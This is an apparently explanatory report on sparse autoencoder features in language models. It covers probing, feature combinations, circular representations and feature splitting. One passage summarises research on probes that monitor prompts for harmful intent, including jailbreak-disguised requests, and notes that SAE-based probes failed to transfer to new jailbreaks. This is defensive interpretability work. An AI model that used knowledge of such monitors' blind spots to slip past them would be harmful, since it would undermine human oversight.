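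This test is hard to pass because the search can try ten rounds of examples and needs only a few successes. Even features whose meaning nobody disputes might fail it. Running it on a feature for Arabic script, for example, would show how much of the failure is specific to reasoning. The insertion experiment is more convincing because it applies the same procedure to every feature and compares the results with the original text.

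Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might favour a cue word over the reasoning that accompanies it. In their simplified model, an activation is

h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another, and it spreads randomly over k − 1 other directions with an expected squared length of 1. An L1 penalty with weight λ shrinks every feature by λ/2, as derived earlier, and removes those that start out smaller. The more directions g covers, the smaller its part along each one. The expected squared length that survives in the code is at most

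b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ √(k − 1) / (2b)

With λ/b = 0.5, this is about 48% of the original b² if the reasoning covers 16 directions, but only 1.4% if it covers 100. The cue lies along one direction and loses only λ/2. So even a dictionary with the correct directions could keep the cue and lose most of the reasoning. They prove a similar result for TopK. Their experiments therefore don't show that the models lack a representation of reasoning. They acknowledge that this representation may be spread over many features.

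### Matching the control to the error

No single control catches all of these mistakes. In the earlier pair of sentences about the shop, an analyst might want to label a feature "closing" because it is active on the sentence with "closed" but not on the one with "opened".

| What could be wrong | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The feature differs by chance | A correction for multiple tests, then new pairs |
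| It responds to the word "closed" | Other words for the same event, such as "shut" |
| It depends on the rest of the sentence | New templates, such as "They had closed the museum by noon" |
| It responds to an error in the edited sentence | A second comparison sentence that is grammatical |
| The "closed" sentences are mostly about shops and the "opened" ones about museums | Using every subject with both verbs, or repeating the analysis without the shops |
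| It responds to anything described as closed | Look-alikes such as "a closed question", and "closed" inserted into unrelated text |
| It has no influence on the model's output | Removing it and comparing the effect with that of removing random features, on both sides of each pair |

The order of the controls matters because failing each one means something different. If the feature fails on new pairs, there is nothing left to explain. If it fails on "shut", only the label has to change. A failed removal test is harder to interpret because the model may not use the information, or may have another copy of it elsewhere. In either case, the feature could still accurately record the difference between the two sentences.

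## How many features does it take to tell the two inputs apart?

In the LinguaLens study, one feature was active on all 80 past-tense sentences and none of the 80 comparison sentences, so a single feature can be enough. Other distinctions have no such feature, and an analyst may need ten features or a thousand. Researchers estimate the number by training probes on more and more features until the score stops rising.

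### What a probe measures

Most of the probes in these studies are logistic regressions. Given a list of numbers z, such as feature strengths, the probe computes

P(side A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + c))

and training finds the weights w and the constant c that best fit a set of labelled examples. The score has to come from new examples, because a probe with more inputs than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones.

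| Input to the probe | What a high score shows |
|---|---|
| One feature | An analyst could read the distinction from one number |
| k features | A short list is enough |
| The full code, f | The distinction is somewhere in the active features |
| The pre-activations, π | It is in the scores, perhaps below the selection cutoff |
| The raw activation, x | It is in the model's activation, in a form that a weighted sum can read |

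If the full code separates the two inputs much better than a few features do, the SAE has spread the distinction over many features. If the raw activation separates them better than the full code does, the SAE has lost some of the distinction or made it harder to read.

The pre-activations are a special case. Since π = W_enc x + b_enc, any weighted sum of them is also a weighted sum of the entries of x:

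w·π + c = (W_encᵀ w)·x + (w·b_enc + c)

A linear probe on all the pre-activations is therefore equivalent to a linear probe on the raw activation. If the two probes score differently, the cause is the training procedure or the choice of features, not missing information.

The full code contains no information that x lacks, but a linear probe on the code can sometimes compute things that a linear probe on x can't. If two features cover opposite ends of a line, the sum of their strengths measures how far the activation is from the middle in either direction, which no weighted sum of the entries of x can do.

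A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified three news topics with an AUROC of about 0.99 each. The feature was responding to the length of the text, which happened to differ between topics. The model's activation therefore contains information about length, but the model may never use length to work out the topic.

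### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose a feature's values follow a bell curve on each side of a distinction, with the same standard deviation, and the two averages are d standard deviations apart. If both sides are equally common, the best cutoff is halfway between the averages, and the accuracy is

Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its average. With d = 0.5, the accuracy is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. An analyst who looked at this feature alone would do little better than someone tossing a coin.

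Now add up n features of this quality. The difference between the two averages grows n times. If the features vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum grows only √n times, so d becomes d√n. If every pair of features has a noise correlation of ρ, the standard deviation grows faster, and the accuracy is

Φ( (d/2) √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ) )

| Number of features | Accuracy with independent noise | Accuracy with a correlation of 0.1 |
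|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 16 | 84% | 74% |
| 64 | 98% | 77% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 79% |

64 features that are each nearly useless can together tell the two inputs apart almost perfectly, but only if their errors are unrelated. A correlation of 0.1 between the errors limits accuracy to 79%, however many features the analyst adds. Some correlation is likely, because all the features come from the same activation and respond to the same sentence. But correlation isn't always harmful, because if two features share noise and shift in opposite directions, subtracting one from the other removes much of the noise.

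Bell curves describe pre-activations better than activation strengths, most of which are zero. A sparse feature can also do badly on its own because it is active on so few inputs. If 20 features are each active on a different 5% of the sentences on side A and never on side B, the best accuracy with one of them is 52.5%, but with all 20 it is 100%. The probe needs all 20 features to classify the whole dataset, even though only one of them differs within any single pair.

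A score that rises with the number of features is consistent with both accounts. The analyst can distinguish the accounts by counting how many of the probe's features are active on each sentence.

### What a single feature can do

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets and ran them through Gemma 2 9B. They read the SAE's features at the last token of layer 20 and looked for the best single feature for each dataset. The results varied widely:

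| Dataset | AUROC of the best feature | Automatic description of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 0.999 | Rooms in a house, particularly living rooms |
| Is the place in Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers and scientific authors |
| Does the athlete play basketball? | 0.943 | Basketball teams, players and terms |
| Is the historical figure male? | 0.892 | References to women |
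| Is the headline from Obama's presidency? | 0.782 | Strings of numbers |

For two bell curves of equal width, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), so 0.782 corresponds to a d of about 1.1 and an accuracy of about 71%. That is far better than chance, but the description suggests the feature has nothing to do with Obama. The Italian feature separates the places almost perfectly, so its description is probably wrong or incomplete.

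Even the living-room feature is narrower than its score suggests. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the feature's AUROC fell to 0.64. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. The feature separates texts that contain certain English words from texts that don't, which is less than most people mean by the concept of a living room.

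In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract distinction: whether a question has an answer in the given text. On SQuAD, a standard collection of passages and questions, the best single features at layer 31 of Gemma 2 reached an accuracy of about 0.8, compared with about 0.9 for a probe on the raw activation. They also tested four other datasets, covering short passages, yes-or-no questions, equations with missing variables and questions about celebrities. In each of the five datasets, they found a feature with an accuracy above 0.8.

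The features that separated answerable from unanswerable questions often differed between kinds of text. A feature that worked on SQuAD could do well on equations and badly on yes-or-no questions. The raw-activation probe was also inconsistent and did badly on celebrities. A single feature may therefore separate answerable from unanswerable questions in one kind of text without representing answerability in general.

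Probes measure what an analyst can get from chosen features. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, instead measured how well the average feature distinguishes between classes. For k classes, their separability score for one feature is

D = √( JSD / log₂ k )

where JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the feature's values over all classes together minus its average entropy within each class. The score is 0 if the values are distributed identically in every class and 1 if they never overlap. They compared SAE features with the individual coordinates of Gemma 2 2B's activation vector.

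| Classes | Model's own coordinates | SAE with 16,000 features | SAE with 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of named entity | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

SAE features separate the classes better on all five datasets. The size of the improvement is harder to interpret, because a feature scores 1 if all its activations belong to one class. A feature that is active on only one noun would score 1, even though it would be useless for classifying other nouns. Sparsity can therefore raise the average without making the classes easier to tell apart. The square root also makes weak features look better. With two classes, a feature whose class averages are half a standard deviation apart scores about 0.21, although it classifies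 only 60% of examples correctly.

In the same study, Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 features with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. In the smaller SAE, about 18% of the features on these lists were on all four, compared with about 38% for the model's own coordinates. The SAE reduces the overlap, but many of its strongest features still respond to every part of speech.

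### What happens when the probe gets more features

Kantamneni and colleagues chose features by mean difference and found that, on almost all of their datasets, the probe's AUROC kept rising as they increased the number of features from 1 to 512. The rise was mostly smooth, though on a few datasets it jumped when they added a particular feature. SAEs with more active features per token also gave better probes, while dictionary size had little effect.

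More features didn't help as much with answerability. Heindrich and colleagues built groups of up to five features by combining the 50 best groups of the previous size with the 500 best single features. On the data used to choose them, larger groups were more accurate, but only slightly better than the best single feature. Three features that are each 80% accurate and have independent noise should reach about 93% together, and five should reach 97%. The actual groups did much worse, so their members probably made many of the same mistakes. On the other datasets, the groups were no better than the best single feature, and some were worse.

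In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results that contributed to the team's decision to deprioritize SAE research. They tried to detect prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. They made the task harder by including jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, and harmless instructions, such as to count the words in a harmful request.

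A probe using a single SAE feature from Gemma 2 9B couldn't fit even the training examples. The study's summary says about 20 features are needed, though its detailed results show five closing most of the gap. A small set of features was therefore enough for prompts like those in training. But on new datasets and new jailbreaks, these sparse probes did noticeably worse, while probes on the raw activation remained almost perfect. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

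The number of features needed can differ greatly even within one study. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used an SAE with about 512,000 features on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to detect harassment, violence, factual errors and positive film reviews. About 1,000 features generally worked best, but the exact number made little difference, and ten were competitive for harassment when there was plenty of training data.

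Extra features can also help a probe learn labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models check 1,000 labels from CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The models' majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a classifier using one feature matched the vote most often, followed by a probe on 128 features and then a probe on the raw activation. This comparison favours the single feature, because a classifier that fits the original labels well must do badly where those labels are wrong. Across all 1,000 sentences, the three classifiers were about equally accurate.

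The best evidence that a small part of the code can be enough comes from images. In *FailSAE*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) used a classifier to predict whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, would classify an image correctly and, if not, whether the cause was an ordinary mistake, a corrupted image or a deliberate attack. They averaged each SAE feature over the whole image, kept the K strongest and set the rest to zero, so K is a cutoff on the usual list sorted by activation strength.

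| Features kept | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 88.1% | 76.8% | 73.0% |
| 500 | 87.9% | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| All 49,152 | 87.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% |

Accuracy rose as K increased from 50 to 300 and then fell slightly, so the strongest 300 features, 0.6% of the dictionary, did at least as well as all of it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only 0.4 percentage points lower with all the features than with 300. That difference could be noise, since results for two competing methods varied by about half a point between runs. The 2.3-point drop on CIFAR-100 is less likely to be noise.

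The training may have caused some of this concentration. Ma, Liu and Zhu fine-tuned the SAE on the failure labels, and only the features that survived the cutoff received a signal from those labels. This rewarded the SAE for putting useful information into its strongest features, which ordinary SAE training doesn't do. The classifier was also a five-layer network, which can use combinations of features that a logistic regression can't. Even 300 features are still far more than anyone would read by hand.

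### What the code loses

If an SAE's features match the model's concepts, a probe on them might need less data and be less sensitive to chance patterns in the examples. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by comparing two sets of methods. The first contained five standard methods applied to the raw activation, such as logistic regression and small neural networks, and the second added SAE probes. For each dataset, they chose the method from each set that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data.

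The practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also didn't help on average with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, the researchers call the results "substantially more negative" than those they had published earlier.

Reading only the last token may put SAEs at a disadvantage, since the relevant feature could be active earlier in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each feature's maximum over all tokens, the share of datasets on which the SAE probe won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when they also gave the raw-activation probe access to every token through a simple attention mechanism. The comparison depends on a handful of datasets, since these percentages match one, nine and four wins out of 46, although the paper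 describes a sample of 60.

Tillman and Mossing are more positive about SAEs. In most of their tasks, SAE probes that used the maximum over all tokens beat raw-activation probes on the last token. They didn't test the kind of attention-based probe that removed much of the SAE's advantage in the other study, so part of the benefit may come from using all the tokens.

They also compared features before and after applying the selection rule. For film reviews, where most of the relevant information seems to be at the last token, a probe on that token's pre-activations nearly matched the raw-activation probe, as expected from the algebra if the selected features cover the relevant directions. They note that the selection rule destroys information by setting all but about 64 of the 512,000 scores to zero.

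Using pre-activations instead of activation strengths made no real difference when the maximum was taken over all tokens. The probing used a JumpReLU rule, so a feature that exceeds its threshold anywhere in the text has the same maximum pre-activation and maximum activation strength. The two maximums differ only for features that are inactive throughout the text. Pre-activations are therefore most useful for comparing two prompts at a single token, where more features are inactive.

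Smith and colleagues tested the loss in another way, by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. For a probe with weights v,

v·x̂ = v·b + Σᵢ fᵢ (v·dᵢ)

This probe uses every active feature, but each feature's weight depends on its direction. It did significantly worse on new kinds of prompts than a probe on the original activation. The paper infers that the SAE discards information about harmful intent. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how much a probe with freely chosen weights could have recovered from the same code.

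In a discussion of these results, Sam Marks argued that sparse probes don't test how completely an SAE decomposes activations. Even with a perfect decomposition, he said, a probe on a few features might not transfer to new data much better than an ordinary probe. He thought the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap still suggests that the SAEs didn't find the right concepts, perhaps because harmful intent isn't a single concept for the model.

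Marks is right that poor transfer alone doesn't show that an SAE is incomplete. But his objection doesn't affect the finding that no single feature could fit the training data. Whatever the reason, one feature of these SAEs wasn't enough to detect harmful intent.

### Broad classes and minimal pairs

None of these studies trains and tests its probes on true minimal pairs. Some come closer than others.

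| Study | What the probe or score distinguishes | Closeness to minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Occupations, countries, news topics, grammaticality and many others | Mostly broad classes |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Answerable and unanswerable questions | The celebrity and equation sets use fixed templates, but don't match examples in pairs |
| Tillman and Mossing | Harassment, violence, factual errors and sentiment | Broad classes; no factual question has both right and wrong answers in the data |
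| Smith and colleagues | Harmful and harmless requests | Mostly broad classes, with some harmful text inside harmless instructions |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Parts of speech, entity types, topics and emotions | Broad classes |
| Ma, Liu and Zhu | Correct and incorrect image classifications | Includes altered versions of images, but doesn't compare them with their originals |

The celebrity questions are the closest in form. Two prompts can be identical except that one names Gerard Butler and the other an invented person. But the invented names combine common first names and surnames, so a feature for ordinary-sounding names could separate the two groups without encoding who is famous.

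Broad classes usually differ in many ways, so a probe has many ways to separate them. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried to tell human writing from ChatGPT's, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop. In a well-made minimal pair, both texts would end the same way, so this feature would be useless. A fine distinction may therefore need more features than a broad one, or none of the obvious features may work.

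But pairing also removes noise that both texts share, as in the paired version of Cohen's d. Suppose a feature's averages are d standard deviations apart, and its values on the two members of a pair have a correlation of r. The chance that it is higher on side A of a given pair is

Φ( d / √(2(1 − r)) )

With d = 0.5, one feature puts 64% of pairs in the right order when the texts are unrelated, and 87% when r = 0.9. Four such features, with independent noise in their differences, would order 99% of pairs correctly. Classifying single sentences took 64 features of the same quality to reach 98% accuracy. Minimal pairs may therefore need fewer features than broad classes, provided that changing one word shifts the features as much as changing the whole class does, though often it will shift them less.

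A probe for minimal pairs can take the difference f_A − f_B as input, with the order of the two texts swapped at random so that there are two classes to learn. If it classifies single sentences instead, both sentences in a pair have to be in the same set, training or test. Otherwise, a probe that has memorised "the shop closed early on Friday" as an example of side A may also assign "the shop opened early on Friday" to side A, because nearly all the words are the same. Its accuracy could then fall below 50% even if the features separate the two sentences well.

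## How can a combination of features carry a distinction that no single feature carries?

A linear probe adds up evidence from many features, but the weight it gives one feature never depends on the others. Some distinctions depend on how features occur together. Two features may each occur on both sides of a distinction but occur together on only one side (a conjunction). The same features may also be active on both sides but differ in their relative strengths. In a special case, the model represents a quantity as a position on a curve, and several neighbouring features each cover part of the curve.

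### Features that matter only together

Suppose feature N is active on negated phrases, and feature G is active when the adjective is "good" and inactive when it is "bad".

| Phrase | N | G | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0 | 1 | Favourable |
| "not bad" | 1 | 0 | Favourable |
| "bad" | 0 | 0 | Unfavourable |
| "not good" | 1 | 1 | Unfavourable |

Each feature is active on half of the favourable phrases and half of the unfavourable ones, so neither alone predicts the judgement better than chance. No weighted sum of the two classifies more than three of the four phrases correctly. Adding their product makes it possible to classify all four, since N + G − 2NG is 1 for the favourable phrases and 0 for the others.

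The usual search for separating features would miss N, the negation feature, because its mean activation is the same for favourable and unfavourable phrases. N is the only feature that changes between "good" and "not good", and between "bad" and "not bad", but it is higher on the unfavourable side of the first pair and on the favourable side of the second. A later layer of the model may well already represent whether the phrase is favourable, in which case an SAE trained on that layer could have a single feature for it.

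Real SAEs contain features that identify something only in combination. For *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined the features active on years. Most of the SAEs learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. A feature for years ending in 7 would be active on both 1987 and 1997, and one for the 1980s on both 1987 and 1983, but only 1987 would activate both features.

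Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes two meanings of "distributed representation". In composition, a model represents an item by combining features that each have their own meaning, such as a year's decade and its final digit. Ten decade features and ten digit features can describe a hundred years, and whatever the model learns about the 1980s feature applies to all ten years of that decade. In superposition, unrelated features share coordinates only because the model has too few dimensions for them all. Using more of one leaves less room for the other, because composition needs several features active at once and superposition works best when few are active.

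SAEs are meant to undo superposition, but even a perfect one would leave composition in place. An analyst with a complete and correct list of features might still need to read two of them together. Training doesn't always keep the parts separate, though. If the decade and digit features have perpendicular directions of length 1 and both have a strength of 1, the L1 penalty is 2λ. A single feature for 1987, with a direction of length 1 along their sum, needs a strength of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. If 1987 is common enough to justify its own feature, training may favour the merged one.

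### Does the model encode combinations separately?

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks encode how features combine separately from which features are present. "Surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis", for example, and a list of the separate features wouldn't show this. Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on layer 16 of OpenLLaMA-3B, then trained a second network to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from its features. The second network has a linear part and a part built from pairs:

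Σᵢ fᵢ wᵢ + Σ_{i<j} fᵢ fⱼ (vᵢ ⊙ vⱼ)

Here wᵢ and vᵢ are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A pair contributes only if both features are active, so this part could represent a conjunction.

The second network reduced the reconstruction error by 23.4%, but the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction. Like an ordinary decoder, that part adds the same vector for a feature regardless of what else is active, so it provides no evidence about combinations. When Claflin trained everything together, the linear part alone reduced the distortion of the model's next-token predictions by 50.9%, and including the pairs raised the reduction to 51.9%.

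Claflin also looked for an effect on the model's output. A further SAE, trained on the pair part, produced 7,500 "integration features". Claflin changed the strength of the one that responded most strongly to differences in formality and emotion between texts. The effect on the model's scores for formal words depended on whether the words were also emotional (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence because it comes from one feature chosen out of thousands, in one layer of one small model, and Claflin couldn't work out what the feature represents. Networks surely compute interactions between features, but these results don't show that networks store those interactions in a separate code.

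### The same features at different strengths

When inputs on both sides of a distinction have the same active features, a list of those features can't tell them apart. *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) reports possible examples from a study of contradictions and paradoxes, which differ from ordinary falsehoods because a false statement can be coherent. Lee took 17 cases, such as an object that is "entirely red and not red at the same time", and added three rewordings and a coherent control for each. Gemma 3 4B was asked to label each of the resulting 85 prompts as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It labeled 55% correctly and called 58 of the prompts paradoxes.

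Lee then used an SAE with 16,384 features to encode the layer-12 activation at the last token of each prompt. About 11 features were active per prompt. Several of the features that differed most between the labels, including two for coherent prompts and two for contradictory ones, were active on nearly every prompt and differed mainly in strength. One candidate feature for paradoxes was active only on paradoxes, but on just three of them (9%).

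Lee used the same 85 prompts to select these features and to display their differences, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The coherent prompts are also all controls, which could differ from the other prompts in unintended ways. Worse, the strengths of several always-active features correlated strongly with the length of the activation vector (up to 0.91). A contradiction might simply change the vector's length, which would change many strengths at once.

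The ratio between two features' strengths could help show whether inputs differ only in scale. If the strengths go from 4 and 2 to 8 and 4, the ratio is unchanged and the difference may be only one of scale. If they go from 4 and 2 to 4 and 3, the ratio has changed, so the difference isn't only one of scale. Lee doesn't report ratios, so it's unclear which kind of change occurred.

### Reading a position from two strengths

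Now suppose the model represents a quantity as a position on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE has a feature centred at every 45 degrees. Each feature has the strength

f = max(0, cos(angle from its centre) − 0.6)

Two inputs at 15 and 20 degrees then activate only the features centred at 0 and 45 degrees.

| Position | Feature at 0° | Feature at 45° | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.366 | 0.266 | 1.38 |
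| 20° | 0.340 | 0.306 | 1.11 |

Both inputs activate the same features in the same order of strength. This holds for every position between about 8 and 22.5 degrees, so the ranking of features can't be used to tell positions in that range apart. The strengths change by only 0.026 and 0.040.

The ratio is an imperfect guide to the position because it also depends on the vector's length. If the vector at 20 degrees were 27% shorter, the ratio would be 1.38 there too, because subtracting 0.6 removes a larger fraction of the weaker feature's strength. An analyst can correct for this by adding 0.6 back to both strengths before dividing. The ratios are then 1.12 at 15 degrees and 1.04 at 20 degrees, whatever the vector's length.

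The decoder reduces the difference further. If its directions have equal lengths and point at the features' centres, the two reconstructions point towards 18.8 and 21.3 degrees, so a difference of 5 degrees shrinks to 2.5.

### Circles for days and months

Language models seem to represent some concepts on circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature for latitude and longitude could split into two independent numbers, and a feature for dog breeds could split into parts of which only one is active at a time. A circle doesn't split in either way, because a point's horizontal coordinate limits its vertical coordinate to two values, and usually neither coordinate is zero.

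To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's features by the similarity of their decoder directions and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Out of 1,000 groups, the day, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined score for irreducibility. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They are unsure why they didn't find more interpretable multi-dimensional features.

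An SAE can cover a circle with different numbers of features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on artificial circles and spheres, which are examples of manifolds (smooth curves or surfaces). When all the points on a circle were equally far from its centre, the SAE could keep lowering its loss by adding features that each covered a narrower stretch, until it had dozens. They worry that real SAEs might use most of their features this way. In one simulation, a single common manifold took up so many of an SAE's 100 million features that the SAE learned only 3 million distinct ones.

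When the distance from the centre also varied, the SAEs learned about two features per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, which would be four for a circle. Engels and colleagues saw this kind of variation in real activations, where the circles are closer to slices of a cone. Michaud and colleagues consider this variation the strongest argument against their own worry, but leave open which pattern real SAEs follow.

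With only four features, the ratio of their strengths matters even more. If the features are at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with no threshold, the same two are active over a quarter of the circle, and the same one is stronger over an eighth of it. For example, a position of 15 degrees gives the features at 0 and 90 degrees strengths of 0.966 and 0.259, and 20 degrees gives them 0.940 and 0.342.

The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama fall between a compact set of axes and a neat division into separate stretches. Individual features respond to a limited part of a manifold, but they overlap, and reconstructing the manifold well takes many more of them than it has dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. It makes the group hard to recognise from any one member, so they look for groups using a model from physics, the Ising model:

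p(s) ∝ exp( Σᵢ hᵢ sᵢ + Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ )

Here sᵢ is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't. The term hᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together after accounting for the other features, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Strong negative couplings are useful too, because features that cover separate stretches of one curve are rarely active together.

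In a test with nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising model's couplings clearly separated the three groups. A simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, also separated them. The similarity of decoder directions did not, but Engels and colleagues used it to find their circles, so nine features are probably too few to settle which method is better. The Ising model also ignores how strongly features activate. It could show that the features at 0 and 45 degrees belong together, but it would treat the inputs at 15 and 20 degrees as identical.

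### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A position between two days on the circle is only informative if the model uses it to represent something. Engels and colleagues thought the circle in Mistral 7B might represent time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

Newer evidence makes this less likely. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved the day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the day about as far as clock times did. Almost all the variation between clock times (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

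They then edited the activation and asked the model to predict an hour, with prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the day halfway towards its neighbour changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An edit of the same size along the part of the early-to-late difference outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. So a difference of 5 degrees between two prompts about Monday could easily be a side effect of some unrelated word.

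Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations in the gap either. On sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed close to the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days. It moved towards the centre as the odds became more even, and was 21% to 27% closer at an even split. Gupta and colleagues didn't use SAEs, but in an SAE this shift would probably appear as the same day features at lower strengths.

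The researchers conclude that the circle is really seven separate states. Days of the week are an easy case because there are exactly seven, and the researchers acknowledge that colours and other continuous concepts may behave differently.

### Does the SAE create these combinations?

Combinations of features are partly a product of the SAE. How many features cover a circle, and where each one begins and ends, depends on the dictionary and the training loss. Bhalla and colleagues point out that several sets of features can describe the same curve equally well, which may help explain why features differ between training runs. The features at 0 and 45 degrees are therefore probably not units of the model, though the position they encode may be.

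To test whether models use a day's position on the circle, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day, they replaced its position with that of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane they had found by grouping SAE features worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. When they reused both planes at layer 6, only the SAE plane still worked, so the SAE had evidently recovered something that the model uses.

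Having a circle doesn't guarantee that the model can use it for a given task. GPT-2 has circles for days and months, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months.

A model that represents months as a circle doesn't necessarily calculate by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model often answered "February". Copying in the other direction often made it answer "14", or sometimes "114". The model combined the two numbers at layer 18, but the circle for the answer didn't reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25.

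However, the sum itself is a combination: Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents it as positions on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. For 14, the position on the period-2 circle shows that the number is even, and the position on the period-5 circle shows that it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Many sums have one of these properties, but among the numbers up to 20 only 4 and 14 have both. When the researchers switched off two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the sum was even, or even when it was odd. The model therefore relies on a conjunction. Feucht and colleagues found it with probes and individual neurons, so it's still unknown whether an SAE would have separate features for "even" and "remainder of 4" or merge them into one for 14.

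## Does a larger dictionary give each distinction its own feature?

The number of features in an SAE partly determines whether it merges "even" and "remainder of 4" into one feature for 14. A small dictionary needs broad features to cover many different inputs. A larger one has room for narrower features and does separate some inputs that a smaller one represents the same way. But its general features can fail to activate on some inputs they should cover, and many of its features don't recur when researchers retrain the SAE.

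### How features split

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the 4-million-feature SAE had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting.

Feature splitting helps when two prompts would otherwise activate the same broad feature. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask found one feature for weekdays in a GPT-2 SAE with 768 features, and separate features for the individual days in one with 49,152. The broad feature's direction was close to the average of the individual days' directions. If the small SAE has no other feature that tells Monday from Tuesday, the difference between them ends up in the reconstruction error. In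 the larger SAE, changing Monday to Tuesday switches off one day's feature and switches on the other's.

That switch can make a difference look bigger than it is, because features that split from the same parent have similar directions. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.9, replacing one with the other at strength 1 moves the reconstruction by √(2 − 2 × 0.9), or about 0.45. If the directions were perpendicular, the reconstruction would move by 1.41, yet both changes look the same in a list of active features. If the features cover a continuous curve, they may keep splitting even though there is no real boundary between them.

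An SAE doesn't need a separate feature for every comparison. With one feature for each of a thousand verbs, it can tell apart all 499,500 pairs of those verbs. But rare concepts may not get a feature. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept has about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text is slightly below one divided by the number of features in use. For an even chance, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion features in use. Their largest SAE had only about 12 million, because 65% of its features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

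That SAE had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could list them all. But the search covered only the five strongest features at the end of each prompt, so it could have missed weaker ones. In the same study, when Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the California feature ranked only 97th by strength across the prompt, yet it was among the five features whose removal most affected the answer.

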